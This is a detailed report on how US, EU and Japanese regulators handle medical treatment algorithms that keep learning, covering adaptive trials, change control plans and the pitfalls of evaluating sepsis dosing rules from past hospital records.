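Congress created the option of making some changes without prior approval, and the FDA has described it as a way to reduce the regulatory burden, but regulators did not design it for software that changes every week. A device change takes effect, for these purposes, on the day the sponsor distributes the new version to investigators. If each new treatment rule is a new version, a year-long trial with weekly updates has 52 changes. The sponsor has five working days to notify the FDA of each change, so the notice for one update would fall due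 just as the next update arrived. Each notice would have to summarize the data behind the change. If the sponsor relied on its usual design controls, the notice would also have to state that a risk analysis found no new risks and that testing showed the new version worked as specified. Any update that significantly altered the design would need approval first, which would halt the learning while the sponsor waited.

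The developer can avoid this by describing the device in the investigational plan as the procedure that turns each week's data into a new rule. The description would include the reward, the patient information the procedure uses, the update schedule, the range of doses and the probability of trying each one. Running the procedure would then follow the plan, and only a change to the procedure itself, such as a new reward, would need a notice or approval. Part 812 does not address software that updates itself, so the developer would have to settle this with the FDA beforehand. The argument is good because the FDA already accepts the same reasoning about trial designs. The FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Medical Device Clinical Studies* (2016) defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications based on accumulating study data."

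However, even if the procedure is fixed, the FDA cannot know in advance what the software will do in week 30. If the software chooses among five doses for each of the 1,024 kinds of patient in the earlier example, there are 5¹⁰²⁴ possible treatment rules, too many to test. The developer can limit how bad any of them could be, for example by capping the dose, limiting how much the rule can change in a week, and having the software return to the previous version if patients do worse. The Montreal insulin trial similarly sent large changes to a clinician. For the vasopressor trial, these limits would probably matter more to the FDA than the learning method.

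The tooth-brushing developer has far fewer duties because the study is classed as nonsignificant-risk. The table's rules on changes do not apply to such studies, so the developer would not have to file the weekly updates with the FDA. The ethics committee would still have to approve changes to the study it reviewed, so the developer should describe the learning procedure to the committee from the start.

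### What regulators expect of trials that adapt

The FDA's 2016 guidance covers device studies that change as data come in. Its *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is the American edition of a draft by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common guidelines. E20 is mainly about trials meant to confirm that a treatment works, and it would apply directly if the vasopressor team were comparing two drugs and using an algorithm to assign them. Neither document is binding, and both fit less well when a trial randomizes patients at fixed odds to learning software or usual care, because the adaptation happens inside one arm. Their principles are still the best available guide for such a trial.

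E20 still appears to be a draft. ICH's members endorsed it for consultation in June 2025, and the FDA published it that September, marked "Not for implementation." Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* lists only one final guideline from the June 2026 assembly, an annex on good clinical practice. After the next assembly, in November, ICH announced that it had adopted a guideline on drug stability, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon*. Neither account mentions the adoption of E20.

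Under both documents, the sponsor should plan the adaptations before the trial begins. According to E20, the plan should cover the number and timing of the interim analyses, the type of adaptation, the expected rule for making it and the statistical methods. E20 generally favors methods that remain valid if the investigators depart from the rule, for instance because of an unexpected side effect. This is hard to satisfy with the weighting methods that correct for adaptive assignment, because they depend on knowing the probability of each assignment. If nurses sometimes overrule the vasopressor software, the developer needs to record all overrides and plan how to analyze them.

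The sponsor must also control the chance of a false positive, which is a conclusion that a useless treatment works. Testing the data at five evenly spaced points, with the usual 5% threshold each time, gives a false positive in about 14% of trials of a useless treatment. Stricter thresholds at each point fix this. The main problem the FDA draft raises with response-adaptive randomization is that patients' prospects may change during the trial, as in the earlier example of winter and summer patients. One remedy it describes is to change the randomization odds at only one or a few points, then combine the results from each stage using weights chosen in advance. Weekly updates would change the odds far more often. ICH also discourages assigning treatments without any randomness, which counts against using a deterministic rule like UCB1 in a confirmatory trial.

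Thompson sampling also faces an obstacle because it is Bayesian, and regulators have not yet fully harmonized E20's section on Bayesian methods. The obstacle is limited, because a sponsor may use Bayesian methods to guide adaptations as long as the final analysis controls false positives.

For complex designs, the sponsor has to simulate the trial many times under different assumptions and report how often it goes wrong. E20 suggests that 100,000 or more simulated trials per scenario may be necessary to estimate the false positive rate. If the true rate is 2.5%, 1,000 simulated trials estimate it only to within about one percentage point, while 100,000 estimate it to within a tenth of a point. But more simulations cannot correct a wrong assumption about patients, and the draft acknowledges that nobody can simulate every possible situation. For the vasopressor software, the sponsor would need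 a model of how patients in shock respond to each dose, which is much harder to build than a model of a trial with two success rates.

Interim results also need to stay confidential, because no statistical adjustment can undo the bias that arises when investigators know which treatment is ahead. Under E20, outside statisticians should prepare the data for an independent committee to review, and the sponsor should normally not see the results. The odds of assignment should also change without the sponsor's involvement. Software can make those changes, but the engineers who built a learning system usually want to watch it learn so that they can catch faults. In a confirmatory trial, a separate team would have to monitor it instead. Doctors in the vasopressor trial would also see the recommended doses change from week to week, and could guess what the software had learned.

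*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies and European industry groups praised the draft overall but objected to having to justify choosing an adaptive design, which they thought took more effort than justifying a conventional one. The objection is reasonable for familiar designs such as planned early stopping, which E20 treats as adding little uncertainty. The requirement is easier to defend for an algorithm that updates weekly, because its data can mislead in many ways.

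The rules are looser for early trials. For an exploratory trial, E20 would allow a protocol that describes general principles instead of an exact rule, because a separate trial will usually check the findings. The FDA's device guidance similarly accepts unplanned changes in early feasibility studies. The vasopressor developer's most realistic route is therefore to let the software learn in a small early study, then lock it and test it in a conventional trial. The early study would still need an IDE.

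Locking the software during a trial also makes the results easier to interpret. If 20 new patients a month receive the software's recommendations and it updates weekly, only about five receive recommendations from each version. A trial of the learning software would measure the whole process, including early mistakes, and give almost no evidence about the final version. A developer would need that evidence to sell the final version. To sell software that keeps learning, the developer would also need permission for the changes.

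### Clinical investigations in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also defines devices by their intended medical purpose and leaves out software for general well-being. To test a device on people in order to bring it to market, a sponsor applies to each member state where the trial will run. When the trial can start depends on the device's class. Software whose errors could cause death is in class III, the highest, so the vasopressor developer would have to wait for authorization. A member state has 45 days to decide after accepting the application as complete, and 20 more if it consults experts. If the tooth-brushing software counted as a device, it would be in a low class, and its trial could usually start as soon as the member state accepted the application as complete, unless an ethics committee had refused it. Academic studies not meant to support marketing follow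 lighter EU rules plus national law.

Weekly changes are even harder to make under the EU rules than under the American ones. A sponsor must notify member states of any change likely to have a substantial effect on participants' safety or rights, or on the reliability of the data, and wait at least 38 days before making it. If each new vasopressor rule were such a change, five more weekly updates would be due before the first could take effect. A European developer therefore has even more reason to have the authorities review the learning procedure once, at the start.

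The EU's AI Act adds further rules. It exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research, as well as testing before a product reaches the market, unless that testing takes place in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows real-world testing of some high-risk systems outside regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised programs for trying out new products. As adopted in 2024, the article covered only the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. Medical devices generally count as high-risk under Annex I instead, so Article 60 did not cover them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the article to them as part of a package of amendments. Lawmakers have since passed a revised version of the package, so a developer would need to check the amended article.

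Even with the extension, Article 60 would not replace the device rules, because it leaves other EU and national law on testing such products in force. It would also suit the vasopressor trial badly. It limits testing to six months, renewable once for six more, and requires that people be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. Doctors can disregard a recommended dose before giving it but can't reverse it afterward.

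A developer who wants to run the same trial in several countries also faces inconsistent expectations about evidence. In *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Shanmugam, Rajendran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 56 papers and official documents on AI devices and found that these inconsistencies still exist, including for systems that keep learning.

### Gottlieb's proposal for academic medical centers

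Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that Congress should create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centers both develop and use. The framework would regulate these models, but not as commercial medical devices. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan, but three interviews are weak evidence of how the field as a whole would react.

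In February 2026, UC Health, the University of California's health system, made a similar proposal in *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes*, urging the health department to set up regulatory sandboxes for AI in care. UC Health runs six academic health centers and would stand to gain from such a program.

Gottlieb's idea suits learning algorithms in some ways. A center that builds its own vasopressor software has the patient records, the specialists and the authority to switch it off. It also has less of the commercial motive that worried Sparrow and colleagues. But the center would be judging its own product, and the only check from outside the development team might be the center's own ethics committee. A single center also learns more slowly than a group of hospitals that pool their data.

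The EU already exempts devices that hospitals make and use themselves from most of its device regulation. To qualify, a hospital must meet the general safety requirements, run a quality system, and explain why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. It may not transfer the device to another legal entity, so two independent hospitals could not rely on this exemption to share one learning model.

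## Permission to let an authorized algorithm keep changing

Suppose the vasopressor software from the last section has done well in a conventional trial and the FDA has authorized it for sale. The agency's evidence covers one version, so if the software then learns from the patients it treats, hospitals will soon be using a version the FDA has never reviewed. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine*, called this the *update problem*. A regulator can authorize only the version it reviewed, which then never improves and may go out of date, or it can authorize software that adapts, though its evidence will then describe a version patients no longer receive.

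US device law favors the first option. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so makers generally have to apply again for later changes. This would be unworkable for software that updates every week.

### From a 2019 proposal to current guidance

In April 2019 the FDA proposed a way around this. A maker would describe its planned changes in the original application, along with the tests each change would have to pass, and the FDA would review this *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The maker could then make those changes without applying again. The FDA authorized the first plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law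 firm alert. Congress wrote the plans into law for all types of devices in December 2022.

The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a reissue of a December 2024 text that covers the same ground. According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the guidance explains what a plan must include, how the FDA reviews it and when a change still requires a new application. Neither edition is binding, and a maker does not have to submit a plan. Officials explained in the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the 2024 text, that a maker without a plan can still apply separately for each significant change.

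Babic and colleagues thought regulators should put less effort into plans for future changes and more into continuous monitoring. A locked algorithm can also go wrong, for instance when a hospital starts to treat sicker patients or buys a new monitor, and no plan for changing the software would detect that. This objection is sound, but it supports requiring monitoring as well as plans, because monitoring alone would catch a bad update only after patients had received it.

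### The three parts of a plan

The first part of a plan, the *description of modifications*, lists each change the maker intends to make. The FDA recommends that the list contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also has to state how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will make the updates, and whether every copy will change in the same way.

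The second part, the *modification protocol*, describes how the maker will collect data, keep the test data from the model's developers, retrain the model, and tell users about the update. It also specifies which tests the new version must pass. If a version fails a test and the maker cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, the maker must not release that version.

The third part is the *impact assessment*, in which the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the tests control the risks.

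The guidance's example closest to a dosing algorithm is hypothetical software that recommends ventilator settings for a clinician to enter. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software for patients with a particular condition, for whom there was too little data at first. The manufacturer must check the new recommendations against patients' outcomes and adverse events, using criteria fixed in the protocol, and release the update only to the hospitals it applies to.

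### A plan for the vasopressor software

The vasopressor maker might propose only to retrain the model every three months on new data from the hospitals that use it. The drug, the dose range, the patient information the model uses and the kind of patient would stay the same. Suppose 70% of patients treated with the original version reach their target blood pressure within an hour. The protocol could require that a new version fall short of that rate by no more than a set margin and cause no more injuries to the fingers or gut than the original. The impact assessment would have to consider, among other things, whether a version that is better on average might underdose some smaller group.

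Choosing the margin is difficult. To show that a new version is no more than 5 percentage points worse than the old one, with the usual error rates, the maker would need outcomes from about 1,300 patients on each version. If ten hospitals each treat 20 such patients a month, collecting these outcomes would take more than a year for each update. A margin of 10 points would require about 330 patients on each version, or a little over three months, but it would allow the success rate to drop from 70% to nearly 60%.

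Small losses can also add up. Suppose each new version is 3 points worse than the one before. Under the 10-point rule, each would have about an even chance of passing a comparison with its predecessor, and if four passed, the success rate would fall to 58%. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor. The fourth version would have less than a 1% chance of passing a comparison with the original.

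The maker also has to get these outcomes before releasing the new version. Past records show how patients did on the doses they received, not on the doses the new version would have recommended. Trying the new version on patients may count as a clinical investigation, and the FDA asks makers to confirm that their data collection follows the rules for such investigations. So even when a change control plan spares the maker of a dosing algorithm a new application, the maker may still need to run a new study.

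### Changes that fall outside

A plan must keep the device within its intended use, meaning its general purpose. The FDA thinks most changes to the indications for use, which specify the condition and the patients, are also too hard to assess in advance. The table applies the guidance's examples to the vasopressor software.

| Change to the vasopressor software | New application needed? | Similar example in the guidance |
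|---|---|---|
| Quarterly retraining that follows the protocol and passes its tests | No | Alarm software retrained to give fewer false alarms |
| Quarterly retraining, judged by a different standard from the one in the protocol | Yes | Ventilator software validated against a different reference standard |
| Warning of shock before blood pressure falls | Yes | Alarm software that turned out to predict instability in advance |
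| Use in children, if the FDA authorized it only for adults | Yes | Imaging software extended to a new group of patients |
| Recommending fluids as well as vasopressors | Yes | Feeding-tube software that also learned to detect a collapsed lung |

Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application too. If a maker departs from its plan, the law generally treats the device as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seize it or go to court to stop its sale.

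### Software that updates itself

The guidance explicitly includes automatic, continuous learning among the changes a plan can cover, and StarFish Medical, a device-design consultancy, confirms that the 2025 text still does. But the FDA promises only to consider such plans. It notes that automatic updates are more complex to review, suggests that makers limit how far the software can change, and recommends discussing the plan with the agency before applying. In all six of the guidance's example devices, the maker makes the changes itself.

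Several ordinary requirements become harder to meet when nobody supervises each update. The software would have to run its own acceptance tests and reject any version that failed. Frequent updates also create more chances for a bad version to be accepted. If the software generated one unacceptable version a week for a year, and each had a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing the test, the chance that at least one reached patients would be 73%. The maker must also keep the labeling accurate for the version in use, including any changes specific to one hospital, which is much harder with 365 versions a year than with four.

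The guidance does not discuss exploration. It describes suitable changes as those meant to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, and exploratory doses do not obviously fit. A maker could argue that exploration improves later versions, but Sparrow and colleagues use that argument to classify pooled learning as research. Even with a plan, the maker would probably still need ethics review and might also have to follow the rules for investigational devices.

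### Why insulin pumps may tune themselves

Some devices already adapt to their users without a change control plan. One is Omnipod 5, Insulet's insulin pump, which sticks to the skin and works with a glucose sensor. The FDA cleared it in January 2022, before Congress wrote such plans into law.

Every five minutes the software gives a small amount of insulin, or none, depending on where it expects the wearer's glucose to be in an hour. The part that learns is the *adaptive basal rate*, an estimate of the background insulin the wearer needs, which the software uses as a baseline for its doses. The wearer replaces the pump about every three days, and the new one starts with a rate based on recent insulin use.

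The software adapts within tight limits. The wearer or their doctor chooses a glucose target between 110 and 150 mg/dL (6.1 to 8.3 mmol/L), which the software cannot change. It also does not change the settings for calculating mealtime doses. It stops insulin when glucose falls below 60 mg/dL (3.3 mmol/L), caps automatic delivery, and sounds an alarm if it has been giving the maximum, or nothing, for too long. If the sensor's readings stop, it uses the lower of the adaptive rate and the wearer's preset rate.

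The FDA could authorize this because the procedure for setting the rate never changes, although the rate does. The vasopressor developer could make the same argument, but Insulet had an easier case. Its trial, reported in *Multicenter Trial of a Tubeless, On-Body Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Brown, Forlenza and colleagues, 2021), tested the procedure directly by following 240 people for three months as the pump adapted to each of them. HbA1c fell by 0.71 percentage points in children and 0.38 in older participants, though there was no comparison group. The sensor also shows within hours whether a rate is wrong, and a mistake in one person's rate affects nobody else.

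Software that pools data has none of these advantages, and injuries from a bad vasopressor update might take days to appear. The Omnipod 5 clearance is therefore a good precedent for devices that adjust to one patient, such as the Montreal insulin app, but a weak one for software that learns from pooled data.

### The 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices built on generative AI, such as chatbots that give medical advice. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, proposes no policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The paper is relevant to treatment algorithms because updates are harder to regulate in generative models, which can change when the device maker retrains them or when another company updates the underlying model, perhaps without telling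 the device maker.

According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering a range of controls on such changes. The lightest would only require the maker to document a change in its own quality records, while the strictest would require authorization first. Change control plans are one option in between. For monitoring, the FDA suggests repeating the original tests at intervals, having clinicians review samples of the device's output, and watching for declining performance. It would ask for more evidence when the software acts more independently or a wrong answer could do more harm. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that the FDA's examples of high-risk advice include how to adjust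 background insulin.

The most important question for learning algorithms is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before authorization in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics, which would benefit, strongly favors this trade. It is more attractive for a device that keeps changing, because the FDA can soon learn little about the current version from a trial of the first. But monitoring detects harm only after it has happened, and the vasopressor example shows that noticing a modest decline can take many patients. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, also doubts that the FDA would follow through, because earlier guidance already allowed this trade and the agency has been reluctant to make it. Lenz adds that the quality rules require makers to recheck a device when its design changes, but a generative model's performance can drift without any distinct change.

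The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice on how to proceed, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, lists patients, care providers and device companies among the commenters. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports judging risk by independence and consequences but wants the scheme refined. It warns that a badly calibrated scheme could delay patients' access or discourage investment.

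The FDA has since listed its guidance priorities for the 12 months from October 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that they include a first draft of guidance on generative AI and a final version of guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use, which has been a draft since January 2025. These are goals, not commitments, and the guidance on change control plans took more than five years to go from discussion paper to final version.

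### Europe and Japan

Under the EU's AI Act, a maker of high-risk AI must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat it after a *substantial modification*. A substantial modification is a change that the maker did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the maker determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This works much like an FDA change control plan, although the Act is less detailed about how the maker must test each change.

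The Act also requires makers to control *feedback loops*, in which a system's biased outputs shape the data it later learns from. Suppose the vasopressor software recommends low doses for older patients and doctors follow it. The next round of training data will then contain few older patients on higher doses, so the model cannot discover that higher doses would have worked better. One remedy is exploration, which here means occasionally varying the doses. The best technical way for European makers to meet this duty may therefore raise the questions about research and consent that they would prefer to avoid.

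These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed revising the device regulation. The revision would move most of the AI Act's requirements for medical devices into device law and let a manufacturer agree on planned changes in advance with its notified body, the private organization that certifies its devices. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it becomes law.

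Since 2020, Japan has allowed makers to have planned changes confirmed in advance. Unlike the American system, Japan's requires the maker to notify the regulator before making each confirmed change, so the regulator always knows which version is about to reach patients. The United Kingdom's device regulator is still working on a framework for generative AI, which its officials discussed with American counterparts in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

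### Who checks the changes

Under an American plan, the maker tests its own updates and keeps on file the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA. If the maker later applies for another change, it summarizes the updates already made, but the FDA does not intend to reassess whether they were adequate. The agency does review the planned tests beforehand, and the penalties for ignoring a plan are serious. Still, the maker chooses much of the data and profits from releasing the update, so it has a reason to resolve doubtful cases in its own favor. It would help if an outside body held the test data. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering a similar role for independent organizations in testing generative AI.

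Updates specific to one hospital are the hardest to check. The FDA allows them if the plan specifies which local conditions justify a change. But a hospital that treats 20 vasopressor patients a month would need nearly three years to supply the 660 patients needed for even the loose 10-point comparison. Its version would in theory suit its patients best, but it would have the least evidence behind it.

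There is also no accepted definition of an adaptive change, according to interviews by Aquino and colleagues with 72 people who develop, buy, use or regulate health care AI in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The study also found several approaches to deciding when a change is significant, and confusion about how the rules apply. The interviews cannot show how often this confusion leads to bad decisions, and they predate the FDA's final guidance. Under that guidance, a change belongs in a plan if it would otherwise need a new application, which still depends on judging whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The EU test is whether the maker foresaw the change and whether the system still complies. A maker who wants to sell the same learning algorithm in both the United States and the EU may therefore have to define its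 changes twice.

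## Testing a treatment rule on past records and in silent running

The easiest evidence to get about a new treatment rule comes from the records of past patients, and the only risk in using it is some loss of privacy. *Off-policy evaluation* uses these records to estimate what would have happened if doctors had followed the new rule instead.

### Reweighting past patients

The most common method, *importance sampling*, looks for patients whose doctors happened to do what the new rule would have done and counts them more heavily. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic formula. For N patients, the estimated value of the new rule is

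V = (1/N) × the sum of wᵢRᵢ over all patients,

where Rᵢ is patient i's total reward (say, 1 for survival and 0 for death) and wᵢ is that patient's weight. The weight has one factor for each of the patient's T decisions:

wᵢ = [P_new(a₁ | s₁) / P_doc(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [P_new(a_T | s_T) / P_doc(a_T | s_T)].

A patient's weight is the product of one ratio for each treatment decision. The numerator is the probability that the new rule would choose the action the doctor took, given the patient's state at that moment, and the denominator is the probability that doctors choose that action in that state. If the rule recommends exactly one dose for each patient state, the numerator is 1 when the doctor gave that dose and 0 otherwise, so one disagreement reduces the patient's weight to zero. If a patient has ten decisions and the doctor's choice matches the rule each time, and doctors make each of those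 choices half the time, the weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

The same weighting corrects the averages in adaptive trials, but here nobody records the probability that a doctor would choose a particular dose. The analyst has to estimate it, and the errors multiply from one decision to the next. If doctors choose a dose 60% of the time and the analyst estimates 50%, the weight after ten such decisions is about six times too large.

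As in adaptive trials, a few heavily weighted patients can also push the estimate above 100%. Suppose that there are 17,000 records, that each matching patient has a weight of 1,024, and that 25 patients match, of whom 20 survived. The estimated survival rate is 20 × 1,024 / 17,000, or 120%. *Weighted importance sampling* avoids this by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

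V = (the sum of wᵢRᵢ) / (the sum of wᵢ).

The estimate is now 20/25, or 80%. The weighted form varies less but is biased when few patients match. With one matching patient, the estimate is that person's outcome. The bias shrinks as more patients match.

### Seventeen patients out of 17,000

Few records match a rule because the treatment given has to agree with it at every decision. The table shows how many of 17,000 records would match a rule throughout, assuming that agreement at one decision doesn't affect the chance of agreement at the next. Eighteen decisions cover three days of treatment, with a new choice every four hours.

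| How often doctors made the rule's choice | 5 decisions | 10 decisions | 18 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 530 | 17 | fewer than 1 |
| 70% | 2,860 | 480 | 28 |
| 90% | 10,040 | 5,930 | 2,550 |

If three of the 17 matching patients died, the death rate under the rule could plausibly be from 6% to 41%. With 480 matches and a similar death rate, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. A rule that departs from current practice often enough to matter is therefore much harder to evaluate than one that closely resembles it.

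Gottesman and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They trained a rule for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on intensive-care records and tested it on 3,855 patients it had not seen. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero. The stays of these patients were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour blocks compared with 13 for all patients. Even a rule that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

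One estimate ranked a rule of never giving fluids or vasopressors above every other rule, including the doctors' own. The only patients whose care matched that rule were those whom doctors had left untreated because they were less ill.

Another approach, the *direct method*, fits a model that predicts the result of each action and uses it to evaluate the new rule. It doesn't require patients whose treatment matched the rule, but the evaluation is only as good as the model. An algorithm that picks the actions with the best predictions will also pick some whose predictions are too high. Gottesman and colleagues' model valued their learned rule at about 70, even though a rule under which no patient died would score only 50. *Doubly robust* methods, like the one Kanrar and colleagues used for adaptive trials, combine such a model with weights. But with past records, the probabilities used to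 compute the weights are also estimates, so both the model and the weights can be wrong.

### Why an effective drug can look harmful

Collecting more records would produce more matches, but it would not fix *confounding*, which occurs when something that influences the doctor's choice also influences the outcome. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death by a fifth, from 50% to 40% in severely ill patients and from 10% to 8% in milder cases. A hospital treats 500 patients of each kind, and its doctors give the drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Of the 500 patients who get the drug, 168 (34%) die, compared with 90 (18%) of the 500 who don't, so the drug appears to nearly double the risk of death.

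If the records include who was severely ill, the analyst can remove the error by comparing patients of similar severity. Otherwise, importance sampling repeats it. Because half of all patients got the drug, the analyst gives everyone the same weight and estimates that 34% would die if all patients got it and 18% if none did. The true figures are 24% and 30%. Using a million records would reduce the margin of error but give the same wrong estimates.

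Hospital records contain a lot about severity, but doctors also act on things nobody writes down, such as how a patient looks. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, warns that reinforcement learning models rely on the assumption that no such hidden factors exist, which is "rarely true." Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can confirm this assumption. Someone who knows the disease has to judge whether the records include everything that matters.

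Confounding can also distort the rule itself. Gottesman and colleagues' algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment, which doctors had almost never tried on them, as potentially better.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn a treatment rule from records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Doctors treat the low blood pressure of sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors but disagree about how much of each to give. The researchers used 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks, sorted patients' measurements into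 750 states, and let the algorithm choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

The AI Clinician's developers built 500 versions from 80% of the development admissions and used weighted importance sampling on the rest to choose one. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. The AI Clinician's rule scored 84.5 and the doctors' 56.9. Ignoring the model's discounting of later rewards, that difference would mean cutting deaths from about 22% to about 8%. The paper itself noted that attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to find new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had all failed, so an effect this large should have raised suspicion. In its announcement, Wighton's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Imperial College London said the system matched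 or beat doctors' decisions 98% of the time.

Testing a rule on other hospitals' records guards against one that only fits a single hospital's habits, but not against confounding, because doctors elsewhere also give more drugs to sicker patients. The AI Clinician paper's other main evidence was that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues had already shown that choosing doses at random, or never treating anyone, could produce the same pattern, because patients on high doses are sicker and their doses are far from most recommendations. Three of the AI Clinician paper's five authors also co-wrote that warning.

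Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that never treating patients had outscored the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the AI Clinician. They argued that the method failed to grade the software on hard cases, because a death despite good care counted against the doctors but hardly counted against the AI Clinician if it would have chosen a different treatment. They also objected to dividing the records into four-hour blocks. A patient's blood pressure can crash and recover on a vasopressor within one block, and the record may then show a patient with normal pressure receiving the drug. An algorithm could learn from this to give vasopressors to people who don't need them.

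They also built their own version from the records of 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. In one case they showed, it recommended neither treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was dangerously low.

The original team replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the system was a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready as a medical device." They argued that Jeter and colleagues had trained a different model on different patients, so its results showed little about theirs, and that one patient's case proved nothing. These are fair points. They also said that the score for never treating anyone came only from the healthiest patients, and that this bias could not explain their own result because the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. That rules out the simplest objection,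 that the method scored the AI Clinician well because it treated less. But they concede that the method can rank a dangerous rule above the doctors' decisions, and they don't show that the patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's recommendations were typical.

The reply also said that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. This rules out bizarre recommendations in those states, but 5% is a low threshold for evaluating the rule. If doctors take the recommended action 5% of the time, only one patient in 400 will receive it at two decisions in a row.

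The team then began testing the system in British hospitals. According to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, the team planned to run it in two National Health Service trusts without showing its advice to the doctors on duty. According to *AI Clinician XP2*, Veeva's copy of a trial registration, the team showed batches of patient data to off-duty intensive-care doctors in XP1, which let it connect the software to live records and check its safety in British patients. The next study would put the software on bedside computers in four intensive-care units. Another registry copy, Decentrialz's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, lists the status of XP1 as unknown. According to the 2026 review *Precision medicine in sepsis*, published eight years after the original paper, the link between matching doses and lower mortality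 still does not show that following the model helps patients, and randomized comparisons are needed.

### When random dosing beats the doctors

The AI Clinician dispute was about one model, but *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) examined the evaluation methods themselves. It used sepsis records from the same Boston database to compare ten dynamic treatment regimes, which are treatment rules for a series of decisions. Four came from reinforcement learning, one imitated doctors, and five were deliberately naive, such as choosing doses at random or always giving the maximum. The study scored the rules with nine metrics, three definitions of the reward and 13 groups of patients, repeating each combination five times, for 17,550 evaluations.

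The best method depended on the reward. One reinforcement learning method performed best most often when the reward was based on an early-warning score, and another when it was based on survival. When the reward was based on organ failure, imitating doctors performed best more often than any of the four reinforcement learning methods.

With the early-warning reward, where scores closer to zero are better, the doctors' actual treatment scored −4.39. Under weighted importance sampling, random dosing scored −3.84, apparently better than the doctors. A version of the same metric that averages over resampled data put random dosing at −4.40, level with the doctors. Under the doubly robust method, always giving the maximum dose scored −0.19, the second-best score of the ten, and even a rule of never treating anyone scored better than the doctors. Luo and colleagues reasonably conclude that when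 a random rule beats intensive-care doctors, the metric is probably at fault.

They also traced part of the trouble to the analyst's model, whose estimates tended to be worst for the choices it gave a low probability. Patients whose doctors made those choices get the largest weights. A standard technique for correcting the model's probabilities made some extreme weights larger.

The experiments used one disease and one database, and reinforcement learning beat imitation on almost every metric for some groups of patients, so they don't rule out learning treatment rules from records. But they show that a single favorable score is weak evidence for a rule unless it is compared with the scores of rules known to be bad.

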